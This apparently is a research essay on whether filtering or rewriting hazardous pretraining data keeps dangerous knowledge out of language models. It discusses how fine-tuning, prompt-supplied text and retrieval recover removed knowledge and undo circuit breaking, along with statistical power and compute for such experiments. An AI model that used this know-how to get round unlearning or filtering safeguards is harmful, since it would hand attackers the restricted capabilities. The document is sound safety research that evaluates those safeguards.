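The October 2026 protein study used models that read proteins as strings of amino acids. The researchers trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, left viral proteins out of the training data for some of them, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins. They counted a model as recovered when it matched an unfiltered model of the same size.

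Recovering the ability to predict viral proteins took 0.29 to 0.44 exaFLOPs at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion. (An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.) Even 24 exaFLOPs costs less than $80 in chip time, not counting the work of finding and preparing the proteins. The figures are ranges because the researchers tested the models only every 500 steps. The two smallest models had already recovered by the first test.

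Larger models learned more from each step, but they started further behind their unfiltered counterparts and needed more tokens overall. Each token also takes more computation in a larger model, about four times as much at 3 billion parameters as at 650 million. Counting only tokens would therefore understate how much more computation larger models need. For arms of the same size, tokens and computation give the same ranking, and tokens are easier to understand.

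Researchers should be careful about expressing the fine-tuning needed to recover knowledge as a share of pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that this share fell as models grew, while in the protein models it rose. Rathi and Radford gave their larger models more pretraining text, whereas the protein models all trained on the same amount of data. That difference could explain some of the disagreement.

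### Testing facts that the fine-tuning leaves out

Relearning speed has no natural baseline, so if a model learns to answer 61 after 200 steps of fine-tuning, it is unclear whether that is fast enough to show that the figure was already there. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoid this problem in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* by fine-tuning a model on some of the removed facts and testing it on others.

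The facts have to be independent, so that learning one doesn't help anyone guess another. Suppose a developer has tried to remove 100 recipes from a model. Researchers fine-tune it on 80 of them and ask about the other 20, including quellite. None of the 80 gives quellite's temperature. If the model now correctly answers 61, it must have had the figure already, and the fine-tuning only made it more willing or able to answer this kind of question.

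Deeb and Roger give a strict definition of removal for facts that nobody could guess. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the model's weights after training, and U the process that is meant to remove the fact. The fact is gone only if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. In other words, if the recipe had said 84 degrees instead of 61, the final weights should not be predictably different. Nobody can calculate this for a real model, so the accuracy on the facts left out of fine-tuning serves as an estimate.

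The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three methods of removing knowledge. The methods were RMU, training the model to make the facts less likely, and training it on wrong answers. The facts included the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from MMLU, and a version of WMDP without questions that shared information. Each set had five groups of 157 questions. The researchers fine-tuned on four groups, tested on the fifth, and then repeated this with a different test group. They calculated

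recovery rate = accuracy of the altered model ÷ accuracy of the original model

with both accuracies measured on the test group after the same kind of fine-tuning.

When the model had learned the facts in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that did little damage to its other knowledge. Most of the supposedly removed information was still in the weights. The rate slightly overstates recovery because guessing alone gets 25%. If the original model scored 60% and the altered one 53%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the altered model would have regained only 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

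The test requires evidence that fine-tuning doesn't itself teach the missing answers. Deeb and Roger invented people with random birth years and split them into five groups. They took a model that had never seen these people and fine-tuned it on four of the groups. It got at most 31.2% of the fifth group right, not far above chance. They also built a model that they knew was hiding facts. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to conceal some of those years. Accuracy on the concealed years fell to 35%, and fine-tuning on other birth years brought it back up to 83%.

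A negative result is weaker evidence, because if each fact were hidden in a different part of the network, uncovering some might not uncover the rest. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birth years by ordinary fine-tuning and then tried to remove them, recovery rates were below 35% for two of the three removal methods. The facts may really have been removed in those cases, perhaps because fine-tuning stores them less deeply than pretraining does. A test of rewriting should therefore plant the facts during pretraining, not in a quick fine-tuning run. The method also can't be used for skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts.

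### Recovery curves for the rewriting arms

With 2,000 invented recipes, researchers could fine-tune the model in each arm on 1,600 and test it on the other 400. The training text should state the recipes plainly, without warnings. The temperatures and ingredients should be random. If every grey powder formed at 61 degrees, a model could work out quellite's temperature from the recipes for the other grey powders.

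The delete model has never seen any of the recipes, so its improvement shows what the fine-tuning itself teaches, such as the format of the answers or the usual range of temperatures. This control is needed because related training can raise a model's score even when the model has no hidden knowledge. In the protein study, fine-tuning a filtered model on measurements from non-viral proteins raised its score for predicting the effects of viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214. This gain equaled 63% of its original gap with the unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead. Every arm should therefore be compared with the keep and delete models after the same fine-tuning.

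A separate run would then fine-tune fresh copies of the models on text about the 400 tested recipes, to see how much text each needs to reach a score of 60%. The table gives invented results for both tests, in which the keep model reaches 60% without fine-tuning.

| Model | Score before fine-tuning | Score after training on other recipes | Tokens about the tested recipes needed to reach 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
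| Keep | 60% | 64% | None |
| Delete | 30% | 32% | 40 million |
| Rewrites removed the facts | 30% | 32% | 40 million |
| Rewrites kept the facts but tied them to warnings | 36% | 58% | 2 million |
| Rewrites kept only related background | 32% | 34% | 25 million |

The second test's results can be plotted with tokens on the horizontal axis and score on the vertical axis. If rewriting removed the facts, the rewrite model's curve would match the delete model's, starting low and climbing steadily as the model trained on one recipe after another.

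If the rewrites taught facts that the model can state freely, the curve would start close to the keep model's score. If the model had associated those facts with warnings, the curve would start low and jump within the first few steps, before the model had read about most of the tested recipes. In the invented results, the retained share for this model is 0.2 before fine-tuning and (58 − 32) ÷ (64 − 32), or 0.81, after fine-tuning on other recipes.

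Background knowledge would produce a different curve. A model trained on stripped pages might have learned that quellite is a powder made in secret, but not the recipe. Its curve would start near the delete model's and wouldn't jump, but it might climb faster because the model would already have learned the names. In the table, it needs 25 million tokens, compared with 40 million for the delete model. The test on other recipes suggests that this difference isn't due to surviving facts, since both models gain only 2 points.

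A developer might still care if stripped documents make the missing facts easier to learn, because this helps an attacker who has those facts in a dataset, even though the model never contained them. So the first test is better for deciding whether the model learned the recipes from the rewritten documents, and the second is better for deciding how much protection an open model would have.

The first test is harder with real documents because their facts are rarely independent. Researchers could split the facts by subject, as Deeb and Roger did with MMLU, and check that fine-tuning doesn't raise the delete model's score much.

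### A fair amount of fine-tuning for every arm

Poorly chosen fine-tuning settings can make any model look resistant. If the learning rate is too low, the model barely changes, and if it is too high, training damages the model. The best rate can differ between arms, so a rate chosen for the keep model might be too low to bring out what the reframe model has learned. The researchers would then wrongly conclude that rewriting had removed the facts.

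*DETER* tried a range of learning rates on each model and used whichever reached the target fastest. It also checked that the next lower and higher rates were slower or failed, which makes it less likely that it missed a better one. Deeb and Roger show why such a search matters. They tested RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning on harmful material difficult, and after trying many settings they fine-tuned the RepNoise model to an accuracy as high as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

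Every arm should therefore get the same fine-tuning text, the same maximum number of tokens and the same number of attempts to find good settings, though the chosen settings can differ. As with framing, researchers should choose the settings using one group of facts and report the results on another. Deeb and Roger chose the best learning rate and stopping point using the same questions on which they reported accuracy, which probably raised their accuracies a little.

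It is also better to report how many tokens or how much computation each arm needs to reach a fixed score than to compare scores at the end of a run. The gap between final scores depends on when the researchers stop, because the models may all have learned little after a very short run and nearly everything after a very long one. If one model needs 2 million tokens to reach the fixed score and another needs 40 million, someone deciding whether to release them can tell how much more training the second requires.

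If a model never reaches the target, the researchers should report that recovery takes more than the largest amount of fine-tuning they tried, rather than call the knowledge unrecoverable. They should also test the models often at the start of fine-tuning. With 500 steps between tests, as in the protein study, a sudden return of hidden facts would look the same as a few hundred steps of fast learning.

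## What is learned by putting the text in the prompt?

Someone who has the missing text doesn't need to fine-tune a model on it. They can paste it into the prompt with their question, or let the model find it with a search tool. A model trained on nothing about quellite can still answer 61 if the recipe is in its context, because it can read the figure there instead of remembering it.

### Why a model can use facts it never learned

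In-context learning is a model's ability to use information that appears only in the prompt. It doesn't change the model's weights, so without the passage the model can't answer questions about quellite any better than it could before.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this limits any attempt to control a model by removing knowledge. They give the example of a model that defines animals by their features. A cat has ears, eyes and a tail, a tiger is a big striped cat, and a zebra is big, striped and gallops. Suppose a developer removes every trace of tigers. The model still needs "big" and "striped" for zebras, and it still knows about cats, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols,

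M(X) ≈ M′(prompt + X)

where M is the original model, M′ is the model after the removal, and X is a set of questions about the removed subject. With the right prompt, the second model answers about as well as the first.

The argument also covers a model that never trained on the subject, so it applies even if the filter is perfect. But it rests on examples, and Shumailov and colleagues didn't measure how closely the two sides match in a real model. The match probably depends on how much related knowledge is left and how hard the question is. Copying "61" from a recipe is easy. It is harder to answer a user who says that the liquid is still yellow after nine hours and asks whether to add the ash, because the model has to apply the instruction to wait for green.

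An open-book score depends mainly on whether the model understands the passage and answers rather than refuses. It reveals little about stored knowledge, which a closed-book test measures by giving the model the same question without the passage.

### A thousand questions, with and without the abstract

O'Brien and colleagues built a test of this kind by having Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question for each of 1,000 abstracts of the WMDP papers. They wanted questions that experts could answer from memory and other people would find hard, but that anyone could answer with the abstract in front of them. They told Claude to try not to make the correct answer the longest, and they fixed in advance which letter would be correct. These steps should remove some of the clues that spoil WMDP-Bio.

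The instructions also asked for questions that need deep understanding and solid background knowledge, which doesn't fit well with answers that anyone could find in an abstract. If most of the questions are simple look-ups, a high open-book score shows that a model can match a question to a sentence. If most need background knowledge, the same score shows that filtering left enough biology for a model to follow a research abstract.

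Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well on the open-book test. Deletion kept the facts out of the weights but didn't stop the models from using those facts when they were included in the prompt.

Adding circuit breaking did make filtered models resist answering correctly, even when the abstract contained the answer. The researchers trained small sets of added weights at six layers of a finished model. The training aimed to keep the model's internal activity the same on harmless text and to make it orthogonal to the original, sharing no direction with it, on text about the unwanted subject. This should scramble what the later layers need. Because the subject of the text triggers the change, a supplied passage can set it off as easily as a question can.

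These were base models with no refusal training, so the circuit breaking probably damaged their ability to process the passage rather than training them to refuse. The drawback is that a vaccine researcher who pasted in the same abstract would presumably get the same poor answers.

No defence withstood fine-tuning combined with text supplied in the prompt. This is probably because fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, as it had in the earlier tests, and the abstract supplied the facts that filtering had kept out.

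The open-book test favors the attacker because the prompt always contains exactly the right abstract, whereas a search tool might return the wrong page or nothing useful. On the other hand, O'Brien and colleagues cite earlier research in which models often behaved less safely once they had retrieval tools, so a tool might supply facts and also affect the model's willingness to help. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, lists online retrieval as a limit on what changes to training can guarantee.

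### Vocabulary or caution?

An open-book test is useful for checking whether rewriting changes how a model handles text that someone else supplies. It is a poor way to calculate the retained share, because if the keep and delete models both score well, there is little difference between their scores against which to measure a rewriting arm.

A model trained on reframed or stripped pages has seen the subject's vocabulary many times, so it may follow a technical passage better than the delete model does. Or it may instead have learned from all the warnings to respond to such a passage with a warning.

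Suppose researchers ask the models about planted recipes, such as the one for quellite, first without the recipe in the prompt and then with it, and count the correct written answers. The table gives invented scores, with two possible results for the reframe model.

| Model | Closed-book | Open-book | Difference | Share of missing answers gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 60% | 92% | 32 points | 0.8 |
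| Delete | 30% | 79% | 49 points | 0.7 |
| Reframe, familiar with the vocabulary | 50% | 90% | 40 points | 0.8 |
| Reframe, cautious | 50% | 65% | 15 points | 0.3 |

Subtracting the closed-book score removes the questions that a model could answer anyway. But the delete model then seems to benefit most from the passage, simply because it had the most to gain. The last column corrects for this:

share gained = (open-book score − closed-book score) ÷ (100% − closed-book score)

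This is 49 ÷ 70, or 0.7, for the delete model and 32 ÷ 40, or 0.8, for the keep model, so the delete model makes slightly worse use of the passages.

The table still doesn't explain the differences, and a real experiment would have to justify the labels given to the two reframe models. Three sets of new passages about invented substances would help. These substances appear in no arm's training data, so every model should score at chance without the passage.

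The first set describes hazardous substances. One passage might explain how to make brenlite, a powder whose fumes cause fainting, by dissolving fennic salt in lamp spirit at 47 degrees. The second set is identical except that the substances are harmless, so brenlite becomes a powder that dyes wool blue. The third set covers an unrelated harmless subject, such as pottery glazes, in passages of the same length with as many steps and rare words. The researchers can adjust the glaze passages until the keep model performs as well on them as on the others, then use new glaze passages for the real test.

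| Model | Hazardous substance | Same text, harmless substance | Pottery glaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Delete | 78% | 78% | 85% |
| Reframe, familiar with the vocabulary | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Reframe, cautious | 48% | 85% | 85% |

The delete model does slightly worse whenever the passage mentions fennic salt, whatever the powder is used for, but does as well as the other models on passages about glazes, so its problem is vocabulary. The cautious model handles the same technical words without difficulty when the powder is a dye. Its low score on hazardous substances must therefore come from its response to the hazard.

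That response could be a refusal or the kind of confusion that circuit breaking causes. The probabilities of the answer options would help distinguish the two, since a model that understood the passage should still rank the correct option first. A short round of fine-tuning on harmless data would show how easily an attacker could remove the effect.

Researchers should also alter some of the planted recipes before putting them in the prompt. If the passage gives quellite's temperature as 70 degrees instead of the correct 61, and the keep model answers 61, it is answering from memory. A model trained on falsified pages might likewise answer 84, the false value from those pages, even when the passage correctly gives 61. Its low open-book score would then reflect false information learned in training rather than poor reading or caution.

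These tests of comprehension suit the base models. Researchers can test willingness by repeating them after post-training.

### How much does a searchable fact help an attacker?

*Deep Ignorance* played down the danger of search tools in a footnote, reasoning that if a model can find a hazardous fact online, so can its user, so the model adds little help. By this reasoning, filtering still protects against the danger that matters, a model that supplies facts its user couldn't easily find.

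In autumn 2026, O'Brien called this a mistake that came from thinking too much about the chatbots of summer 2025. The footnote was based on the assumption that a model mainly provides information. O'Brien already knows how to code, but reports "tremendous uplift" from a fleet of Claude agents that run experiments around the clock. Similarly, a person who has found the quellite recipe might still gain a great deal from agents that plan the work, write the heater's software and work out why a batch failed.

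The criticism seems right about the footnote, although one researcher's experience with code is limited evidence about weapons. Agents can do nearly all of a programming job themselves, and an attack on software is a programming job. Making a chemical or a pathogen also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. The old argument therefore looks weakest for hacking and may still partly hold for biology. It also never applied to facts that are hard to find, because an attacker still has to get the text after it is deleted from the training data.

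An attacker who has the text can fit it into a prompt more easily than before. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro can process 1 million tokens at once, according to InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). The WMDP papers average roughly 6,000 tokens each, judging by the size of the fine-tuning runs in *Deep Ignorance*, so about 160 would fit in one prompt. A model may not use that much text well, but the attacker wouldn't have to know in advance which paper has the answer.

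O'Brien concludes that filtering alone can't make an open-weight model safe, and cites *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 paper O'Brien co-wrote, in support. A robust safeguard would have to stop a model both from learning the dangerous subject through fine-tuning and from reasoning about it when it appears in a prompt. O'Brien thinks this requires new science more than scaling up known methods, and wants developers of open models to invest in it immediately. *DETER* is an example of research on the fine-tuning problem. Preventing the model from reasoning about dangerous text in a prompt may be harder because, as the tiger example shows, it uses the same abilities to reason about forbidden and permitted passages.

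O'Brien began the post by worrying that companies treat filtering as a complete solution. One commenter asked which companies were doing so, having seen little about filtering from developers of open models. Another argued that the worry was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering tend to release weak models under the name of a strong one. O'Brien countered that Kimi K3.1 Pro was too capable to dismiss, and that its filtering seemed to have had a weak effect, which the headlines left out. AsiaOne had announced that Moonshot "curbs hacking ability". The second commenter replied that the model Moonshot had demonstrated might matter, but did not expect the weights it was due to publish the following month to matter.

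The commenters have a point about the companies. InternetUA reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid publishing weights that would push the limit of hacking ability further, which is a much more modest claim than saying that filtering makes the model safe. Moonshot also argues that open models let more organisations test their own software for flaws. But these replies concern what developers believe and which models they release. They don't rebut the open-book results, which suggest that a filtered model isn't safe when someone supplies the missing text.

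Developers can more easily control the text supplied to a model if it runs only on their own servers. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers need to screen what goes into a model and what comes out, but expect this screening to have limits because an attacker can split a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. Someone running an open model on their own computer can leave out the screening.

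A model's ability to use text in its prompt can even be an advantage when the developer runs the model on its own servers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could filter dual-use papers out of the training data and keep them in a database that the model can access only for trusted users. A vetted hepatitis researcher would get answers based on the original papers, with the figures intact, while other users would get answers from a model that was never trained on those papers. This would preserve some of the useful science that rewriting is meant to preserve, without putting any version of the hazardous pages into the weights.

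## How large must the experiment be?

Even with good tests, an experiment can be too small to compare deletion with rewriting. Scores depend partly on which questions are in the test and partly on random choices during training. If a model trained on reframed pages scores 3 points above the delete model, the researchers need to know how easily chance could produce that gap.

### Could the existing tests detect half the knowledge?

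Suppose rewriting preserves half of the knowledge that deletion removes, a retained share of 0.5. The strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* lowered the robust multiple-choice score by 7.6 points, from 43.0% to 35.4%. The rewrite model would therefore score about 39.2%, 3.8 points above the delete model.

A score p on n questions has a standard error of √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), so the standard error of the difference between two independent scores on the 868 questions is about 2.3 points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 4.5 points. The expected difference of 3.8 points is smaller than this margin, so a typical result would not be statistically significant. An experiment with one model per arm would detect the difference only 37% of the time.

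The cloze test is better. The same calculation for its 1,076 questions gives a margin of 3.8 points, which is smaller than half of the 11.9-point gap, or about 6 points.

Those margins don't account for both models answering the same questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing models question by question, because some questions are hard for every model and that shared difficulty then cancels out. Suppose only the rewrite model answers 119 of the 868 questions correctly, and only the delete model answers another 86 correctly. The other 663 questions, which both get right or both get wrong, don't affect the difference between their scores. The standard error of that difference is about √(119 + 86) ÷ 868, or 1.65 percentage points, so the margin falls to 3.2 points. If the models' answers were unrelated, only one model would be correct on about 407 questions instead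 of 205, and comparing them question by question wouldn't reduce the margin.

How much real models agree therefore matters. The example assumes a correlation of about 0.5 between the two models' results. This matches a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) that the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of one model's score. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) also found moderate agreement between the answers of small models that differed only in their random choices, about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement might be lower on WMDP-Bio, where weak models guess a lot.

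The paired margins in the table are based on an assumed correlation of 0.5. The last row uses the invented scores from the six-arm design (60% for the keep model and 30% for the delete model), with one question about each of 2,000 planted recipes.

| Test | Half the gap | Margin, unpaired | Chance of detection | Margin, paired | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 868 multiple-choice questions | 3.8 | 4.5 | 37% | 3.2 | 64% |
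| 1,076 cloze questions | 6.0 | 3.8 | 87% | 2.7 | 99% |
| 2,000 planted recipes | 15 | 3.0 | Over 99% | 2.1 | Over 99% |

More questions also narrow the margin. Miller's formula for the number needed to detect a difference d with 80% probability is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V ÷ d²

where V is the variance of the question-by-question difference, which is close to the share of questions on which the models disagree. For a difference of 3.8 points, this gives about 1,270 questions. Detecting a retained share of 0.25 would take four times as many. O'Brien and colleagues' 1,000 questions about paper abstracts, asked without the abstracts, could supply some of them.

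Each question adds its full share of information only if the questions are independent. The quellite recipe has five details, and a model that has learned the temperature has probably learned the solvent too. Five questions on each of 2,000 recipes make 10,000 questions, but if the correlation within a recipe is 0.3, they are equivalent to only about 4,500 independent ones (10,000 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3)). Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times too small. Questions that ask about one fact in three framings also form a group. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) handles this by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates its margins.

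### Luck in training

Training also depends on a seed, a number that determines random choices such as the model's starting weights and the order of its data. Two models trained on the same documents with different seeds will get different scores.

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) measured how much scores vary between training runs, using ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their starting weights. On ARC-Challenge, a science test with 1,165 questions, the standard deviation between models was 0.80 points, and the standard error from the choice of questions was larger, about 1.4 points. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, the standard deviation between models was 0.57 points, and the standard error from the choice of questions was smaller, about 0.37 points.

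Some of this training luck flips individual answers. The paired margin already includes these flips, because they appear as disagreements between the two models. But luck can also shift many answers together, for example if one model happens to learn more biology overall. Adding questions can't reduce these shared shifts, so the researchers have to repeat the training.

With k seeds per arm, the margin is roughly

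1.96 × √(q² + 2s² ÷ k)

where q is the paired standard error from the questions and s is the standard deviation of the shared part between runs. On the cloze test, q is about 1.4 points. If s is 2 points, one run per arm gives a margin of 6.2, slightly more than the 6-point difference the researchers hope to detect. Two seeds reduce the margin to 4.7 and three to 4.2. If s is only 1 point, a single run gives 3.8.

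Nobody has published s for these tests. The four models in *Deep Ignorance* that combined the blocklist and the classifier in different ways have a standard deviation of about 1 point on each test, but that figure reflects differences between their filters as well as chance. Estimates from other work vary widely. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reports standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs at 1 billion parameters. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu (2025) found large differences between seeds at 1.3 billion parameters, even with the data in the same order.

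Researchers can't estimate s from one run per arm. With two seeds in each of six arms, they can estimate it by pooling the six within-arm comparisons. Six is still few, so they should replace 1.96 in the formula with about 2.4.

Training with several seeds also protects against being misled by one bad run. Van der Wal and colleagues trained ten models at each of five sizes and found two outliers, both at 410 million parameters, in which the loss had suddenly jumped during training. If such a run were the only model in the reframe arm, someone running this experiment might wrongly conclude that warnings prevent learning.

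Using the same seeds in every arm should help too. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports results for three seeds of a 3-billion-parameter model. The average score without the paper's extra training stage varied by 0.5 points, but the improvement from adding the stage, measured within each seed, varied by only 0.2 points.

The fine-tuning tests also need more than one run per model. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study with a 1,000-question test, the variation between runs was about twice the error from sampling questions. Fine-tuning takes little compute, so repeating it is practical.

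Before training models with many seeds, researchers can use a single run to find out which tests are noisy. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters and found that tests whose scores fluctuated across a model's last saved versions usually varied most between seeds. This helps researchers choose a test, but they still need many seeds, because saved versions of one model share the same starting weights and most of the same training.

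### "No significant difference" is not a pass

Suppose the reframe model scores 38.0% on the multiple-choice test and the delete model scores 35.4%. The 2.6-point difference is smaller than the unpaired margin of 4.5 points, so it isn't significant. A developer might then announce that reframing is as safe as deletion.

But the 95% interval runs from −1.9 to 7.1 points. The gap between the keep and delete models is 7.6 points, so the result is consistent with reframing that preserves as much as 93% of the knowledge. A smaller test would make a "no difference" result even easier to get. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* notes that researchers across the life and natural sciences routinely mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no difference, despite decades of warnings.

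An equivalence test assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data show otherwise. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) explains the standard version, called two one-sided tests. Researchers choose the smallest difference that would matter, then test whether the data rule out a difference that large in either direction. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) applies this to claims that a compressed model is nearly as good as the original, and states in advance that failing to find a difference will not count as proof of equivalence.

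The test for rewriting is one-sided, because nobody would object if the rewrites taught less than deletion leaves behind. If the researchers accept a retained share below 0.2, rewriting passes when the difference between the rewrite and delete models' scores, plus 1.645 standard errors, is less than 0.2 of the gap between the keep and delete models. The table shows how many questions the test needs for an 80% chance of passing if the rewrites teach nothing extra. It assumes that the models answer the same questions, that the gap between the keep and delete models is known, and that chance differences between training runs don't shift a model's scores across many questions at once.

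| Test | Largest acceptable difference | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Robust multiple choice | 1.5 points | 6,100 |
| Cloze | 2.4 points | 2,000 |
| Planted recipes | 6 points | 360 |

Neither version of WMDP-Bio has enough questions, and random variation between training runs makes the problem worse. If s is 1 point, the multiple-choice test would need six seeds per arm even with unlimited questions. Planted recipes are much more practical. With 2,000 recipes and two seeds, the standard error would be about 2.3 points even if s were 2 points, which is just small enough for a 6-point limit.

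The limit of 0.2 is a judgement about risk, not a statistical result. If a developer already accepts a filter that misses 5% of hazardous documents, for example, researchers could train a model with 5% of the flagged originals left in and use its score as the limit. They must choose the rule for setting the limit before seeing the results, because almost any rewrite can pass if the limit is wide enough. They should also choose one main comparison, such as reframe against delete. With four independent comparisons at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19%.

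*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* checks its procedure by comparing two samples from the same model. Researchers could do a similar check here by running the equivalence test on two models trained with the hazardous documents deleted, using different seeds. If such pairs often fail, the experiment is too noisy to show that any rewrite is equivalent to deletion.

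### The full design and a cheaper one

One complete training run in *Deep Ignorance*, covering 550 billion tokens, took about 15,600 H100-hours (one H100-hour is one chip running for an hour). Six arms with two seeds each would take about 188,000 H100-hours, or two months on the study's 128 chips. The $476,000 contract that paid for all of that project's pretraining would cover the experiment only if an H100-hour cost no more than about $2.54.

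Generating the text for the paraphrase, reframe, strip and synthetic-control arms with a 70-billion-parameter model would take roughly another 23,000 H100-hours, and probably more, because generating text tends to use chips less efficiently than training does. Every seed can use the same rewrites, so they only need to be generated once.

A design that needs less compute varies only the annealing stage. Every arm starts from the same model, pretrained on 500 billion filtered tokens, and then trains on 50 billion tokens that contain the original documents, their replacements or one kind of rewrite. Annealing is one-eleventh of the training, so each arm's annealing takes about 1,400 H100-hours.

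| Design | Pretraining | Branches or full runs | Total H100-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six arms, two seeds, full training | In each run | 12 × 15,600 | 188,000 |
| Annealing only, new checkpoint | 14,200 | 12 × 1,400 | 31,000 |
| Annealing only, released checkpoint | None | 12 × 1,400 | 17,000 |

The option in the last row is possible because EleutherAI released a checkpoint of the strong-filter model from before annealing. The savings could go toward more seeds, which in this design are different orders of the annealing data.

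Branches may also be less noisy than full runs. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) split a 1.6-billion-parameter model into three branches after 90% of its training and finished each on different data of the same kind. The average score over ten tests had a standard deviation of 0.1 points, though scores on single tests differed by up to 1.7 points between branches.

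The design that uses less compute has a weakness, which is that the hazardous text appears only at the end of training. If flagged documents are of average length, the annealing data contains about 5 billion tokens of them, compared with 42 billion in pretraining. The gap between the keep and delete branches might therefore be too narrow to measure a retained share. Running one keep branch and one delete branch first would take about 2,800 H100-hours and show whether the gap is wide enough before the other ten branches are run. If it is too narrow, planting invented recipes more often would widen it.

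Facts learned in annealing also have little time to fade. In a full run, a model might train on a reframed page early and forget the temperature over the next 300 billion tokens. An annealing experiment can't measure this forgetting, so it could make both originals and rewrites look more instructive than they are in ordinary pretraining. It also can't test what happens when, from the start of training, a model sees quellite mentioned only in warnings. By the time annealing begins, the model has already learned how ordinary technical writing works, which might help it separate the recipe from the warning.

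All the branches also share the random effects of a single pretraining run. Most of these effects cancel when researchers compare arms, but a checkpoint could happen to be unusually good at learning from, say, classroom dialogues. Repeating some branches from a second checkpoint would test for this.

### A ladder of model sizes

Small models are appealing because they take little compute to train. If training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, and a run at 1 billion parameters takes about 330 H100-hours.

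Such a run could give the wrong answer, though. In experiments by Rathi and Radford and by Lee and colleagues, the effects of filtering and of changing a text's format both grew with model size. Reframed pages might teach a small model less than the originals do but teach a larger model more, which would reverse the ranking of the two arms.

Magnusson and colleagues tested how well results from small models predict results from larger ones by training models on 25 datasets and comparing the datasets in pairs. In about 80% of pairs, the dataset that was better at 150 million parameters was also better at 1 billion. Extrapolating from several model sizes was no more efficient than using one. The datasets were ordinary text from different sources, and a treatment whose effect depends on model size may be harder to predict.

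Researchers could therefore run the experiment at increasing scales, with many seeds at the smaller scales, which need less compute, and fewer at the largest. These estimates use the compute formula from *Deep Ignorance*, keep its ratio of about 80 training tokens per parameter for the full runs, and assume that chips work equally efficiently at every scale.

| Parameters | Design | Arms × seeds | H100-hours |
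|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | Full training | 6 × 5 | 1,600 |
| 1 billion | Full training | 6 × 5 | 9,900 |
| 3 billion | Full training | 6 × 3 | 54,000 |
| 3 billion | Annealing only | 6 × 3 | 4,900 |
| 6.9 billion | Annealing only | 6 × 3 | 26,000 |
| 32 billion | 10 billion more tokens for a public model | 6 × 2 | 16,000 |

The total is about 112,000 H100-hours, 60% of the cost of twelve full runs at 6.9 billion parameters.

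Planted recipes make it possible to run the experiment across a ladder of model sizes. The smallest models would score near chance on WMDP-Bio, but Gaber and colleagues' 360-million-parameter models learned invented facts well. At the largest size, researchers can use a public model trained on unfiltered data, because that data can't cover compounds that don't exist. The annealing runs at 6.9 billion parameters can also include real proxy papers.

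Each recipe should appear the same number of times at every model size, or a change in the retained share could come from repetition instead of model size. For the smaller models, researchers should score the probabilities of answers as well as count correct ones. Magnusson and colleagues found that small models' answer probabilities were at least as good as their accuracy at predicting which dataset would give the best results at the larger size.

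The 3-billion-parameter models take just over half of the budget, but they are the largest that train on the rewrites from the start. This is also the only size tested with both full training and annealing alone. If the two designs give similar retained shares, the annealing-only results at larger sizes become more credible. If they differ, a change in retained share between 3 billion and 6.9 billion parameters could come from the design instead of the size, and researchers would need some full training runs at 6.9 billion to tell which.

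If the retained share rises with model size, a pass on smaller models shouldn't count as a pass for larger ones. For example, shares of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.18 at three increasing sizes would all meet a limit of 0.2, but the next size up would probably fail. Even the 32-billion-parameter model is about a hundredth of the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a developer of the largest models would have to extrapolate a long way from any of these results.
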